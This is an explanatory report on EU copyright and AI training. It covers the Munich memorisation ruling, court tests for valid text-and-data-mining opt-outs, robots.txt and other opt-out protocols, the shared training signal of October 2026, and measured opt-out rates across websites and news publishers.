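The judgment was not final when the court issued it, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps. On appeal, a higher court could refer the question of memorisation to the Court of Justice. That case would include evidence that the developer trained on the works in dispute, which *Like Company* lacks.

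### If training is lawful but memorised copies are not

Szpunar's view of training and the Munich court's view of memorisation could both become law. A developer could then train on any lawfully accessible text whose rightsholder had not opted out, but would need a licence for each protected text that its model could reproduce. A songwriter could sue over a memorised lyric whether or not they had opted out. A publisher with a valid opt-out could also sue over the training copies, even if the model had retained nothing.

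The benefit would go mainly to owners of text that appears in many places. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that language models memorise more as they get larger and as a passage occurs more often in the training data. The words of a hit song appear on hundreds of websites, while the dolphin article was probably on one or two, so a model is much less likely to have memorised the article. Frontier models are generally very large, so they are likely to have memorised more than small ones. But the owner also has to prove memorisation, usually by getting the model to produce the text, and developers train chatbots to refuse such requests.

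A refusal or an output filter hides the text from users but leaves it in the weights. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the weights would still contain an unlawful copy, and so would every duplicate of them on a server in Germany. The developer would have to remove the text from the model, which is difficult to do reliably, or train a new model without it. In theory, a court order over nine songs could force a company to withdraw a model that had cost hundreds of millions of euros.

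That would literally be the power to stop a model, and it would depend on almost nothing about how useful the nine lyrics were for training. A developer in this position would probably pay, which is what GEMA has been asking for all along. In 2024 it published a licensing scheme under which AI providers would pay 30% of their net income from generating music or lyrics. It could charge more for a model that already exists than for one still being planned, because the developer of a planned model can leave the lyrics out.

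Reducing memorisation need not make the next model worse. Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that language models trained on data without duplicated text produced memorised passages about ten times less often, and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. Their models were tiny by current standards, and the largest models may memorise a passage after seeing it only a few times. But developers already remove duplicates to improve quality, so a rule against memorised copies would give them another reason to do so.

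## What counts as a valid opt-out?

Article 4 gives machine-readable means as an example of an appropriate way to opt out online, but it doesn't specify a file format. Recital 18 mentions metadata (information attached to a file or page) and a website's terms and conditions. Lawyers write these terms for people to read, so courts have had to decide how well software must be able to follow them.

### Can plain language be machine-readable?

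The photo agency in the LAION case wrote its ban on automated programs in ordinary prose under the heading "Usage". According to HLC's *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, the ban also covered indexing, scraping and caching but did not mention text and data mining.

The Hamburg Regional Court suggested in 2024 that an opt-out written in ordinary prose might be enough, although the remark did not affect the outcome of the case. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog, the prevailing view among lawyers had been that prose did not count. The court relied on the AI Act, under which developers are expected to use state-of-the-art technology to find opt-outs. Its argument has merit, because a company whose model can summarise a lease would struggle to claim that it cannot read an opt-out notice.

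Other courts have required more. In *DPG Media v HowardsHome*, a late 2024 case that did not concern AI training, the Amsterdam District Court held that the directive prescribes no single technical standard, but that automated systems must in practice be able to detect and process the reservation.

A Danish court reached the opposite conclusion in October 2025. BoligPortal, a rental housing website, had sued ReData, which had scraped its listings for several years to build a rival platform. The court held that a data and privacy policy on an ordinary web page was enough to opt out, and that BoligPortal did not need to block scraping in robots.txt (BDK Advokati's *BoligPortal v. ReData*). This left the machine-readability requirement with almost no effect, because a computer can load any sentence on the web. The Danish Eastern High Court overturned the ruling on 12 May 2026 and lifted the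 injunction against ReData, and a further appeal is pending (HLC's *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S (Danish Eastern High Court)*).

By then the Hamburg appeal court had set out a similar test in the LAION case. Under it, software must be able to interpret the reservation, not just capture its text, so that an automated process leaves the work out. The agency's notice failed partly because it was in prose and partly because a reader had to work out that its ban on bots and scraping also covered mining.

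The Hamburg judges applied this test to the software available in the second half of 2021, when LAION copied the photograph. In Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), the policy researcher Paul Keller doubts that a court would reach the same result on the same facts in 2025, since language models can now extract meaning from ordinary text. Szpunar apparently takes a similar approach and would accept website terms as an opt-out if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. His view is provisional, like the rest of his remarks on training.

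Cost is no longer a strong reason for a frontier developer not to check websites' terms for opt-outs. If it crawled 50 million sites with terms of about 5,000 tokens each, a small language model would have to process 250 billion tokens, which would cost $25,000 at ten cents per million. Accuracy is a harder problem, since a model that misjudged 1% of the sites would be wrong about 500,000 of them. LAION argued on appeal that a restriction counts only if software can find, understand and classify it without any risk of misinterpretation. This standard is too strict, since site operators make mistakes in robots.txt files too.

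The Danish appeal court's test has a different weakness. Under it, an opt-out is valid only if the automated processes "typically used in scraping" would recognise it and stop. If courts take this literally, developers could keep a new signal invalid by not programming their crawlers to look for it. A better test would be whether a competent developer could detect the opt-out at reasonable cost with the software available at the time. Plain-language opt-outs would then become stronger as models improve. A publisher would still be unwise to rely on one, because a few lines in robots.txt would avoid most of the dispute over validity.

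### Who may opt out, and does it affect old copies?

The reservation has to come from the rightholder, but whoever runs a website controls its robots.txt file. A novelist who publishes a story in an online magazine cannot edit the magazine's file. She can put a plain-language opt-out in the story itself, but a crawler may miss it.

A forum operator may block AI crawlers even though its users own the copyright in their posts. If the users have authorised the operator to reserve their rights, the block should count as a valid opt-out. If they have given it only a non-exclusive licence to display the posts, a developer could argue that no rightholder has opted out. A photo agency that sells licences on behalf of photographers has a stronger claim to act for them, and neither Hamburg court rejected the agency's notice on the ground that the agency, rather than the photographer, had written it.

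A crawler cannot inspect any of these contracts, so developers who respect robots.txt will usually follow it regardless of who wrote it. Most of the largest American and European model companies have promised to follow robots.txt by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. This helps the forum's users, but not the novelist if her magazine allows crawlers.

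The directive also has no specific rule for copies made before an opt-out. Suppose a developer copied the dolphin article in August 2025 and its publisher opted out the following January. The copy was lawful when made, and Article 4 lets the developer keep it for as long as mining requires. The developer could argue that it still needs the copy for its next model. The publisher could reply that each training run copies the text into memory again, and that the exception no longer covers these new copies.

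The publisher's argument seems stronger, because Article 4 permits the use of a work only if the rightholder has not reserved that use, and a new training run is a new use. But the point is unsettled. If developers may go on using old copies, a company that archived the web before most publishers opted out can train on that archive indefinitely, while a newcomer would have to start with works that have not been opted out. On either view, an opt-out does not affect a model that has already been trained, except for any text it has memorised.

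### Signals attached to a web address

Most opt-outs work through robots.txt. The publisher of the dolphin article might write a file like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The first line names GPTBot, the crawler that OpenAI uses to collect training data. The second line bars it from the whole site, since every path on a website begins with a slash. These lines apply only to GPTBot, so the publisher has to add another pair for each developer, and cannot name a crawler it doesn't know about.

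Google fetches pages with its ordinary crawler and checks the Google-Extended entry to decide how it may use them, so there is no separate Google-Extended crawler. The entry covers both the training of future Gemini models and retrieval for Gemini's apps and for Vertex AI, Google's service for businesses. Blocking it does not remove a site from Google Search or lower its ranking, as PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* notes. The toggle in the title is a separate control for AI features within Google Search. Google began testing it after Britain's competition regulator imposed a binding requirement.

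The asterisk in the third group covers every crawler not named elsewhere in the file. The group's last line keeps those crawlers out of the drafts folder and leaves the rest of the site open. The middle line uses Content Signals, a format that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare launched in September 2025. This line allows search engines to index the pages but disallows their use in training. The file does not specify a preference for a third setting, ai-input, which covers feeding a page to a model while it answers a question.

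Software that does not support Content Signals skips the middle line. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) reports that Google's robots.txt parser, for example, drops any line it does not recognise. GPTBot would not apply the line either, because a crawler with its own group in the file follows that group and ignores the one with the asterisk.

Really Simple Licensing, which a group of mainly American publishers and content delivery networks released in December 2025, is designed for publishers who would rather sell access than withhold it. A site uses robots.txt or an HTTP header (information a server sends with a page) to direct crawlers to a licence file, which can set out permitted uses and prices.

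The TDM Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, follows the wording of Article 4 most closely. A publisher reserves the rights by setting a value called tdm-reservation to 1, and can link to a policy with licensing terms. The value can go in a dedicated file on the site, in an HTTP header or in the code of a single page. Since TDMRep refers to text and data mining by name, it avoids the second defect that the Hamburg court found in the photo agency's notice. However, crawlers that do not check for TDMRep will miss the reservation.

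The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has been trying to replace this patchwork for nearly two years. Its AI Preferences working group has two main drafts. One of them, *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), lets a site operator state a preference by adding a Content-Usage line to a robots.txt group, with a path if the preference applies only to part of the site. A server can also send the same statement in an HTTP header with an individual page or image.

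The other draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines the uses that a site can refuse, which has been the harder job. In December 2025 the draft contained only two categories, search and the production of foundation models, and Keller wrote that neither was close to consensus. The definitions matter because a refusal of "AI training" is narrower than a refusal of text and data mining. A bank that scans news articles for signs of trouble is mining them but may not be training a model.

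### Copies elsewhere

If the photo agency blocks every crawler, but a customer licenses one of Kneschke's pictures and puts it on a blog that blocks none, a crawler that visits the blog will find no opt-out in its robots.txt. The same happens when someone pastes a newspaper article into a forum.

Article 4 refers to reservations of rights in works, not in particular copies, so Kneschke could argue that an opt-out on the agency's site protects his photograph wherever it appears. But a crawler that finds the photograph on the blog has no way to connect it to that opt-out. A court that insists on automatic detection would probably find that the opt-out does not cover the copy on the blog, unless the developer had some other reason to know about the opt-out.

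One remedy is to attach the signal to the file. The IPTC, which sets metadata standards for news and photographs, explains that it created a Data Mining property for this purpose with the PLUS Coalition. If Kneschke embedded it in the picture, the reservation would travel with the file to the blog. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) has a related method for attaching a creator's statements to digital media. But websites often strip metadata from the images they publish, and anyone can alter it. Metadata works even less well for text, because copying and pasting an article doesn't copy its file's metadata.

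A registry could get around this by identifying the work from its content. Out-Law News' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* describes a European Commission-funded feasibility study of such a registry. The registry would use digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a work, such as the International Standard Content Code. These stay stable when someone renames a file, converts its format or makes a nearly identical copy. The study found that existing opt-outs were often fragmented and not effective enough, and that an EU registry could help.

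To use a registry of opted-out works, a developer would compute a fingerprint for each item it had collected and discard those that matched an entry. It would have to copy each item before learning of the opt-out, so the law would need to permit that first copy. A fingerprint designed to detect near-identical copies would probably miss a translation or a few paragraphs quoted in a longer page. Looser matching would catch more of these, but it would also remove works whose owners had not objected.

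Somebody would also have to check who owns each work, because the study's proposed registry would not rule on ownership. One person could register another's novel, or two publishers could make conflicting claims. The EU could not easily make registration compulsory, because the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids countries to make foreign authors' rights depend on formalities such as registration. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) therefore presents a registry as a complementary way to opt out, so developers would have to consult it as well as read robots.txt.

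### The shared signal of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would honour one robots.txt signal against AI training. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted the specification to the IETF the same day and wrote that his company had already begun implementing it. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces an example from the draft:

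```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line names a use where a crawler's name would normally go. The other two lines follow the usual syntax, and the longer matching path takes precedence. An operator who writes this refuses AI training on the whole site except the press kit, for which they express a preference in favour of it. Because the format adds no new kind of line, software that already reads robots.txt can look up the use as if it were a crawler's name. This is a practical advantage over the Content-Usage line, which existing software would have to be updated to read.

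An ordinary crawler that finds no group under its own name in a robots.txt file follows the asterisk group. The draft makes an exception for `__usage_ai-training`, so an asterisk group never triggers the signal. A file without a `__usage_ai-training` group therefore expresses no preference about training, and Kelley notes that this includes every robots.txt file published before the draft.

The exception makes sense because site operators wrote their existing rules for other purposes. Many allow all crawlers so that search engines can find them. If the asterisk counted, these operators would appear to have approved training without considering it. Others block all crawlers to save bandwidth. A site that blocks all crawlers has still barred training crawlers from fetching its pages, and it may have a valid opt-out under Article 4, regardless of how its file is interpreted under the draft.

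The new signal governs the use of a page but not access to it. As Sasson points out, a training crawler that respects the signal may still fetch the page, as long as the developer leaves it out of training. Article 4 is stricter in theory, because if a company fetches a reserved page only to mine it, the fetch itself is a copy that the exception does not cover. The distinction matters less for Google and Microsoft, which also crawl pages for their search engines.

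None of the four companies has switched the signal on yet, and they have attached different consequences to it.

| Company | Start | What the signal will cover |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training; a separate setting covers retrieval |
| Google | Early 2027 | Training, plus retrieval for Gemini's apps and Vertex AI |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" from 30 October 2026 | Training of generative foundation models |
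| Anthropic | No date | Training, as the draft defines it |

Google will treat the shared signal as a block on Google-Extended unless the site has a separate rule for Google-Extended. Google-Extended controls both Gemini training and the use of web pages in the Gemini app's answers, so a publisher cannot refuse training and still appear in those answers. Some publishers will accept training in order to appear there.

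Microsoft lets publishers refuse training while leaving a page available for answers, and they can set either preference page by page. But on 1 March 2027 it is retiring NoArchive and NoCache, the tags that sites have used to keep pages out of its AI products. Once it detects either of the new preferences anywhere on a site, it will disregard all the old tags there. If a publisher has old tags on 10,000 pages and sets a retrieval preference on ten of them, it would lose its protection against retrieval on the other 9,990. To avoid this, it would have to convert all the old tags before activating any of the new preferences.

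OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the shared signal a voluntary effort and promises that rules for its existing crawlers will continue to apply. OpenAI has not explained what it will do if a site blocks GPTBot but allows training through the shared signal, or the reverse. Until it does, publishers need to keep their GPTBot rules consistent with the signal.

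Four of the largest AI companies back the signal, but it is not a standard. Kelley's document is an individual draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and it expires on 3 May 2027. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, notes that people submit over 1,000 such drafts a year and that the AI Preferences group has not adopted this one. She thinks the signal may still become the standard in practice if the companies deploy it and websites add it.

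Once that happens, following the signal may no longer be voluntary in practice in Europe. A signal that several major developers detect and act on automatically would comfortably meet the Hamburg test, and another developer could hardly argue in court that it was too difficult to read. A site that adds the lines before February is in a weaker position under the Danish test because crawlers do not yet recognise them, so it should also keep its rules for individual crawlers.

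Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, is more troubled that the companies did not support an equally simple signal for search, which would have let a site allow search and refuse training in the same few lines. They could have done so, since the working group has provisionally agreed most of a definition of search, and Google and Microsoft together have almost the entire web search market. The draft also leaves out retrieval, which the working group is still arguing over how to define. Cooper notes that the industry's attention has meanwhile moved from training to what models do when they answer questions.

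Her criticism is mainly about income and traffic. A news site that refuses training can still lose readers to a chatbot that fetches today's article and summarises it, and the shared signal gives the site no way to object to this. The omission matters indirectly for the training of frontier models, because when a company ties training and retrieval together, as Google does, a publisher that refuses one loses the other.

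### The Commission's list of accepted protocols

The European Commission has been trying to settle which signals developers must look for. Signatories of the Code of Practice have committed to following robots.txt, including later versions that the IETF shows to be workable. They have also committed to following other suitable protocols that standards bodies adopt or that stakeholders agree on through an EU process. Kelley's draft does not yet qualify by either route.

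The Commission opened a consultation in late 2025 to draw up a list of generally agreed protocols. It planned to review the list at least every two years, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* reports that the consultation evaluated seven protocols and revealed strong disagreement. A workshop on 2 June 2026 did not resolve the disagreement, and the Commission postponed the second workshop. In October, Creative Commons complained that there was still no agreed standard and that developers did not respect even existing tools such as robots.txt. It asked for a standard and an EU registry.

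Picture agencies want the Commission to recognise IPTC metadata because photographs spread so easily between sites. Technology companies strongly oppose a longer list. De Champris (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, published by a technology industry policy project, argues that none of the seven protocols is fit for purpose, and singles out TDMRep and CAWG as unworkable. He objects that French publishers developed TDMRep through a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), so it is not a formal W3C standard. He also argues that embedded metadata can be altered, routinely disappears and cannot reliably show who owns a work. He complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops, and wants it to leave the matter to bodies such as the IETF.

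The complaint that websites strip metadata from photographs is accurate, but it only excuses developers when the reservation is missing. If a copy still carries the reservation, its loss from other copies is no reason to ignore it. Metadata may not show who owns a work, but neither does robots.txt, which the industry accepts. The objection to recognising a long list of opt-out formats is stronger. Software that checks seven formats will find pages where they conflict, and somebody has to decide whether a refusal in one overrides permission in another. A rule that any valid refusal takes priority would be simple to program, though it would sometimes exclude works whose owners had no objection.

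Waiting for the IETF also has a drawback, since opt-outs that crawlers do not recognise have little effect in the meantime. The shared signal reduces this problem for publishers who control their own websites, but it does little for photographers whose pictures appear on other people's sites. Those photographers have the most to gain from recognition of embedded metadata.

Even a finished list would not settle which opt-outs are valid under copyright law. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, could use the list when it checks developers' policies under the AI Act. But the Commission accepts that the Court of Justice ultimately decides what Article 4 means. A photographer whose opt-out signal was not on the list could therefore still win a copyright claim if a court found that software could have detected the signal and acted on it.

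## How many websites have opted out?

Few ordinary websites have opted out of AI training, but most leading news sites have. In the five European countries with the best data, between 0.7% and 4% of sites opt out. About a quarter of the world's thousand most visited sites do, as do almost four in five of the biggest British and American news sites. The amount of useful text on the sites that opt out matters more to a developer than the number of sites, but it is harder to measure.

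### Ordinary sites

*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) gives the most detailed count. In October 2026, Lawenda tried to visit every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists drawn from Common Crawl's records, and reached 3,445,751 sites. He counted a site as opting out if its robots.txt barred a named AI crawler from the whole site, or if it used Content Signals, TDMRep, a "noai" tag or a plain-language refusal in a file meant for crawlers. He did not count a ban on all crawlers, because it does not mention AI.

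Only 45,837 sites, or 1.3%, had opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Counting bans on all crawlers would raise the range to between 1.19% and 4.03%.

Nearly all of these sites used robots.txt, either to bar crawlers by name or to include a Content Signals line. TDMRep was the main signal for less than 2% of opt-outs in every country, even though its designers built it around Article 4. Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues surveyed about 4 million domains in *From robots.txt to ai.txt* and also found that robots.txt dominates, while a newer file, ai.txt, is only beginning to spread. Lawenda checked terms of service separately and estimated that fewer than one site in a thousand uses them to refuse text and data mining or AI training.

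These figures are probably too low because he took his lists of domains from Common Crawl's archive. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so sites that bar its crawler, CCBot, rarely enter the archive, and the lists leave out many of the sites that object most clearly.

The error can be measured for Slovakia because its registry publishes every registered .sk domain. Lawenda drew 10,000 of the 493,505 domains at random and reached 7,787 of them. Of these, 4.30% had opted out (95% confidence interval 3.87% to 4.78%), compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. The list had missed about a third of the country's opt-outs. Sites that bar CCBot made up 2.75% of the sites missing from the list and 0.35% of the sites on it, which accounts for most of the difference. The size of the error is unknown for the other four registries because they don't publish their domains.

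Neither method detects a site that uses a service such as Cloudflare to block AI crawlers at the network level, because such blocking leaves no trace in the site's files.

### One company's default

The Czech Republic and Slovakia have much higher rates than Germany mainly because of Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops. Shoptet gives each merchant separate settings for search, AI answers and AI training, and preselects "disallow" for training. Unless the merchant changes this, the shop's robots.txt contains a Content Signals line that allows search and refuses training.

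Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 shops and found that the line had appeared on 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026. So one software release produced most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs within a few weeks. Without it, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%, both close to Germany's.

Opt-out settings reach most of a company's customers when they are on by default, but very few when site owners have to switch them on. Among the platforms with default settings, the opt-out line appears on 60% to 67% of Shoptet's Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops, and 95% of the Polish shops on a rival platform, IdoSell, block AI crawlers. Cloudflare's customers have to choose to let it manage their robots.txt and add AI opt-outs, and at most 2.1% of the sites it serves in any of the five countries do so. Only 0.19% of the live sites in the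 study built with Squarespace, a website builder, had turned on a similar setting.

Platform and hosting defaults account for 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list, 71% on the Slovak list and 15% to 20% on the Polish, Hungarian and German lists. On those last three lists, the largest group consists of files unique to one site, though 43% of these files appeared to be software-generated.

### Popular sites and news publishers

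Opt-outs are more common on popular sites. In Lawenda's data, sites in a public ranking of the most popular domains opt out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest, depending on the country. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found the same pattern worldwide in September 2025, when 10.6% of the million most visited sites and 25.2% of the top thousand completely barred OpenAI's GPTBot. Some of these sites were not objecting to AI in particular, since 4.0% of the million also barred Google's ordinary search crawler.

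A newer count shows how much the result depends on the treatment of unavailable robots.txt files. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covers the 10,000 most popular sites on 25 November 2026. It first reported that 25.2% blocked GPTBot, then cut the figure to 16.8% four days later, although no site had changed its policy. The difference came from 715 sites that had denied AnswerIndex's crawler access to their robots.txt. AnswerIndex first counted these sites as blocking every AI crawler, then removed them because the robots.txt standard lets a crawler treat an unavailable file as no restriction. The lower figure follows the standard, but sites that block an unknown crawler may well block GPTBot too.

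News publishers opt out most. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared news sites that a ratings organisation considers reliable with sites it considers sources of misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reliable sites and 9.1% of the misinformation sites blocked at least one AI crawler. The rate for reliable sites had been 23% in September 2023. *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that 79% of almost 100 top British and American news sites blocked at least one training crawler.

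Blocking is less common beyond the top publishers. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* tracks about 500 publishers. Half block no AI crawlers, and about a quarter block more than twenty.

Publishers often opt out so that they can sell access. In May 2026, Dow Jones, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, began barring all robots by default, except more than 60 that it allows. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) reports that the exceptions include three OpenAI robots. OpenAI has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones' parent company. A Dow Jones executive described the new policy as a signal that others must negotiate. Only about 2% of the sites of 1,000 leading English-language publishers bar all robots by default.

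Opt-outs of this kind may disappear once the developer pays. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo et al., 2025) tracked about 40,000 consistently popular sites and found that 484 removed their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had announced licensing deals with OpenAI. A falling opt-out rate can therefore mean that publishers are getting the deals they wanted.

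### Why the percentages differ

*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) covers a third group of sites, whose owners are unusually eager to be found. It examined the robots.txt files of 569 young software and finance companies on 7 October 2026. Their opt-out rate was close to that of ordinary sites. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), an early study of the sites behind the public training datasets C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, found a similar rate among randomly chosen domains.

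| Source | Sites counted | What counts as an opt-out | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawenda | All reachable sites on five national lists, October 2026 | Any signal against AI training | 0.70% to 3.82% |
| Lawenda | Random sample of Slovak domains, October 2026 | Any signal against AI training | 4.30% |
| Mehri and colleagues | 569 startups, October 2026 | Block on any of seven training crawlers | 3.2% |
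| Longpre and colleagues | Random sample of domains in three datasets, April 2024 | Full block on any AI organisation's crawler | 3.4% |
| Longpre and colleagues | The 2,000 domains with the most text in each dataset, April 2024 | Full block on any AI organisation's crawler | 26.5% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Million most visited sites, September 2025 | Full block on GPTBot | 10.6% |
| AnswerIndex | 10,000 most popular sites, November 2026 | Block on GPTBot | 16.8% |
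| IPTC | About 500 news publishers, 2026 | Block on GPTBot | 38.1% |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | Reliable news sites with a robots.txt file, 2025 | Full block on any of 63 AI crawlers | 60.0% |
| Tobitt | Almost 100 top UK and US news sites, January 2026 | Block on at least one training crawler | 79% |

Most of the spread comes from the choice of sites, but the choice of crawlers matters too. FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent* applies several definitions of blocking to the same 70 large publishers on the same day in July 2026. Of these, 57 (81%) fully blocked at least one AI crawler, 39 (56%) blocked GPTBot, and 16 (23%) blocked OAI-SearchBot, which OpenAI uses for search and not for training. A headline about publishers "blocking AI" could accurately use either of the first two figures. The publishers were hand-picked, so the percentages are weak evidence about the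 industry as a whole.

A count of sites that block any AI crawler overstates how many have opted out of training, because it can include sites that refuse only retrieval and it treats a block on one developer as a block on all. In Lawenda's study, between 20% and 42% of the sites that bar crawlers by name list only one company's crawlers. Longpre and colleagues found that domains barring OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens from the largest sites in C4, compared with 9.8% for those barring Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for those barring Meta's. Site owners had mostly blocked the company they had heard of. If site owners adopt the signal that four companies announced in October 2026, these differences should narrow, at least among the companies that honour it.

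### Sites and tokens

The number of sites that opt out can be a poor guide to how much text a developer loses. In a hypothetical web of 1,000 sites and 100 million tokens, suppose 30 large sites hold 25 million tokens and the other 970 hold the remaining 75 million, about 77,000 each. An opt-out rate of 3% would remove 25% of the tokens if the 30 large sites opted out, but only 2.3% if 30 of the small sites did.

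Suppose that the large sites have opted out and a platform like Shoptet then opts out 100 of the small ones by default. The opt-out rate rises from 3% to 13%, and the loss from 25% to about 33%. A researcher who counted only sites would report that opt-outs had more than quadrupled.

Longpre and colleagues found that, in April 2024, 3.4% of their randomly chosen domains fully barred at least one AI organisation's crawler. Domains with such bans held between 5% and 7% of all tokens in the three datasets they studied, up from about 1% a year earlier. Among the domains with the most text, the share of tokens rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% over the same period. News sites accounted for much of the increase, with bans covering nearly 45% of the news tokens from these large domains.

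Those figures are more than two years old, and they count a token as restricted even if the site barred only one organisation. They also describe the text before developers filter it for quality. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked at FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset of web pages chosen for their educational quality. Over 20% of its tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that had barred Common Crawl by August 2025, although only 9.5% of the million most visited sites barred it. Their sample left out less visited domains, which opt out less often, so the true share for the whole dataset is probably lower. Opt-outs still seem likely to cover more of the text developers want than of the web in general.

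Website terms could change these numbers more than robots.txt does. Longpre and colleagues estimated that terms restricting crawling or AI use covered between 43% and 53% of the tokens in the three datasets. Most of these terms are in ordinary prose and would probably fail the Hamburg appeal court's test. If a higher court accepted them, the share of text under a valid opt-out could rise from well under a tenth to about half, even if no site changed its terms. Lawenda's figure for terms of service is far smaller because he counted only terms that explicitly refuse mining or AI training.

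### Is a platform's default the rightholder's decision?

Article 4 requires rightholders to reserve their rights "expressly". A Shoptet merchant who has never opened the settings page has not expressly reserved anything, at least in the everyday sense. The merchant may also not own the rights, since manufacturers often write the product descriptions and take the photographs.

On the other hand, the merchant chose the platform, can change the setting, and publishes the opt-out on the shop's own domain. People often exercise legal rights through someone acting for them. According to Lawenda, the Hamburg appeal court attributed the picture agency's reservation to the photographer because the agency was his licensee under a contract. The comparison is limited, however, because an agency sells the photographer's pictures and has an interest in protecting them, while Shoptet only runs the shop's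 software.

In *Planet49*, a 2019 case about website cookies, the EU Court of Justice held that a box ticked in advance does not amount to valid consent. A developer could argue that a preselected opt-out is also invalid. But the user in that case gave up protection by doing nothing, whereas the merchant keeps a right that copyright law had already granted, so there is less reason to demand proof of an active choice.

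Lawenda considers the question legally open. A court would probably be more willing to accept the default if the platform's contract disclosed it and authorised the platform to reserve rights for the merchant. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked new customers at sign-up about blocking AI crawlers, and a question like that would be even better evidence. If the courts rejected defaults altogether, roughly three quarters of the opt-outs on the Czech and Slovak lists would lose their legal effect.

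A developer would be unwise to act on this doubt before a court does. It could recognise Shoptet's standard file, as Lawenda did, and ignore the line refusing training, but the file doesn't show whether a merchant deliberately kept the setting or never looked at it.

### What low uptake means

The reason a site has not opted out has no legal effect, but it helps predict how many sites would opt out if doing so became easier.

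*The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025), which is partly about American law, argues that a crawler's operator can reasonably infer the copyright holder's consent from a robots.txt file that contains no prohibition. Longpre and colleagues do not infer consent, and on the facts they are right, because many site owners neither write their robots.txt nor know that it exists. According to Abu-Fadel's *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (2026), Alex Springer, who works for a coalition of publishers, has complained that the new shared signal treats training as permitted by default. His complaint applies at least as well to Article 4, which also permits mining by default.

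Lack of knowledge explains part of the low uptake among artists. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Once the researchers had explained it, 75% of those who understood said they would probably use it. But of 38 artists who had a personal website and already knew about robots.txt, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. The sample probably overrepresents artists who are worried about AI, because the researchers recruited through artists' networks and 71% of those who had taken action against AI used a tool that disguises their pictures from AI models.

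Squarespace gives all its customers the same switch for disallowing AI crawlers. Liu and colleagues found that 17% of artists' Squarespace sites disallowed them, while Lawenda found that only 0.19% of Squarespace sites in general did. The two studies cover different countries and years, but those differences are too small to explain a gap of about ninety times. People who feel threatened by AI do find the switch more often, and most other owners apparently have no strong wish to look for it. Still, more than four in five of these artists had not used it.

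Only 18 of the 569 startups in Mehri and colleagues' sample block a training crawler, and 82.1% name no AI crawler. Ignorance is a less likely explanation here, since these companies make software. Their pages are mostly marketing and documentation, and a company may be happy for a chatbot to have learned about its product.

Fear of losing search traffic is a better explanation for news publishers. All 70 in the FT Strategies study leave Google's search crawler at least some access, but 33 of them fully block Google-Extended, which does not affect search rankings. In January 2026, however, publishers still had to block the search crawler to keep their articles out of the AI summaries in Google's search results. Microsoft also warns that refusing retrieval may make a site less visible in its AI products. These worries mostly concern retrieval, so they should not stop a well-informed publisher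 from refusing training alone. An owner who has heard only that blocking AI makes a site harder to find may not risk refusing either retrieval or training.

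## Do scrapers and public datasets respect opt-outs?

The crawlers that the largest AI companies run under their own names mostly obey robots.txt when collecting training data. But robots.txt only affects future crawling. A developer can still get the same text from an archive made before the opt-out, a copy on another site, or a supplier whose crawler the site didn't recognise. These routes probably bring more opted-out text into training than crawlers that ignore robots.txt, though only the developers know how much they use them.

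### Web archives and the text sets built on them

The non-profit Common Crawl has been archiving the web since 2007. Most months, it publishes a new snapshot of billions of pages fetched by its crawler, CCBot. Each snapshot stores the servers' responses in large files that anyone can download for free. Common Crawl doesn't ask authors first, and relies on fair use under American law. Its executive director, Rich Skrenta, says in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) that CCBot identifies itself to every site, obeys robots.txt and never logs in.

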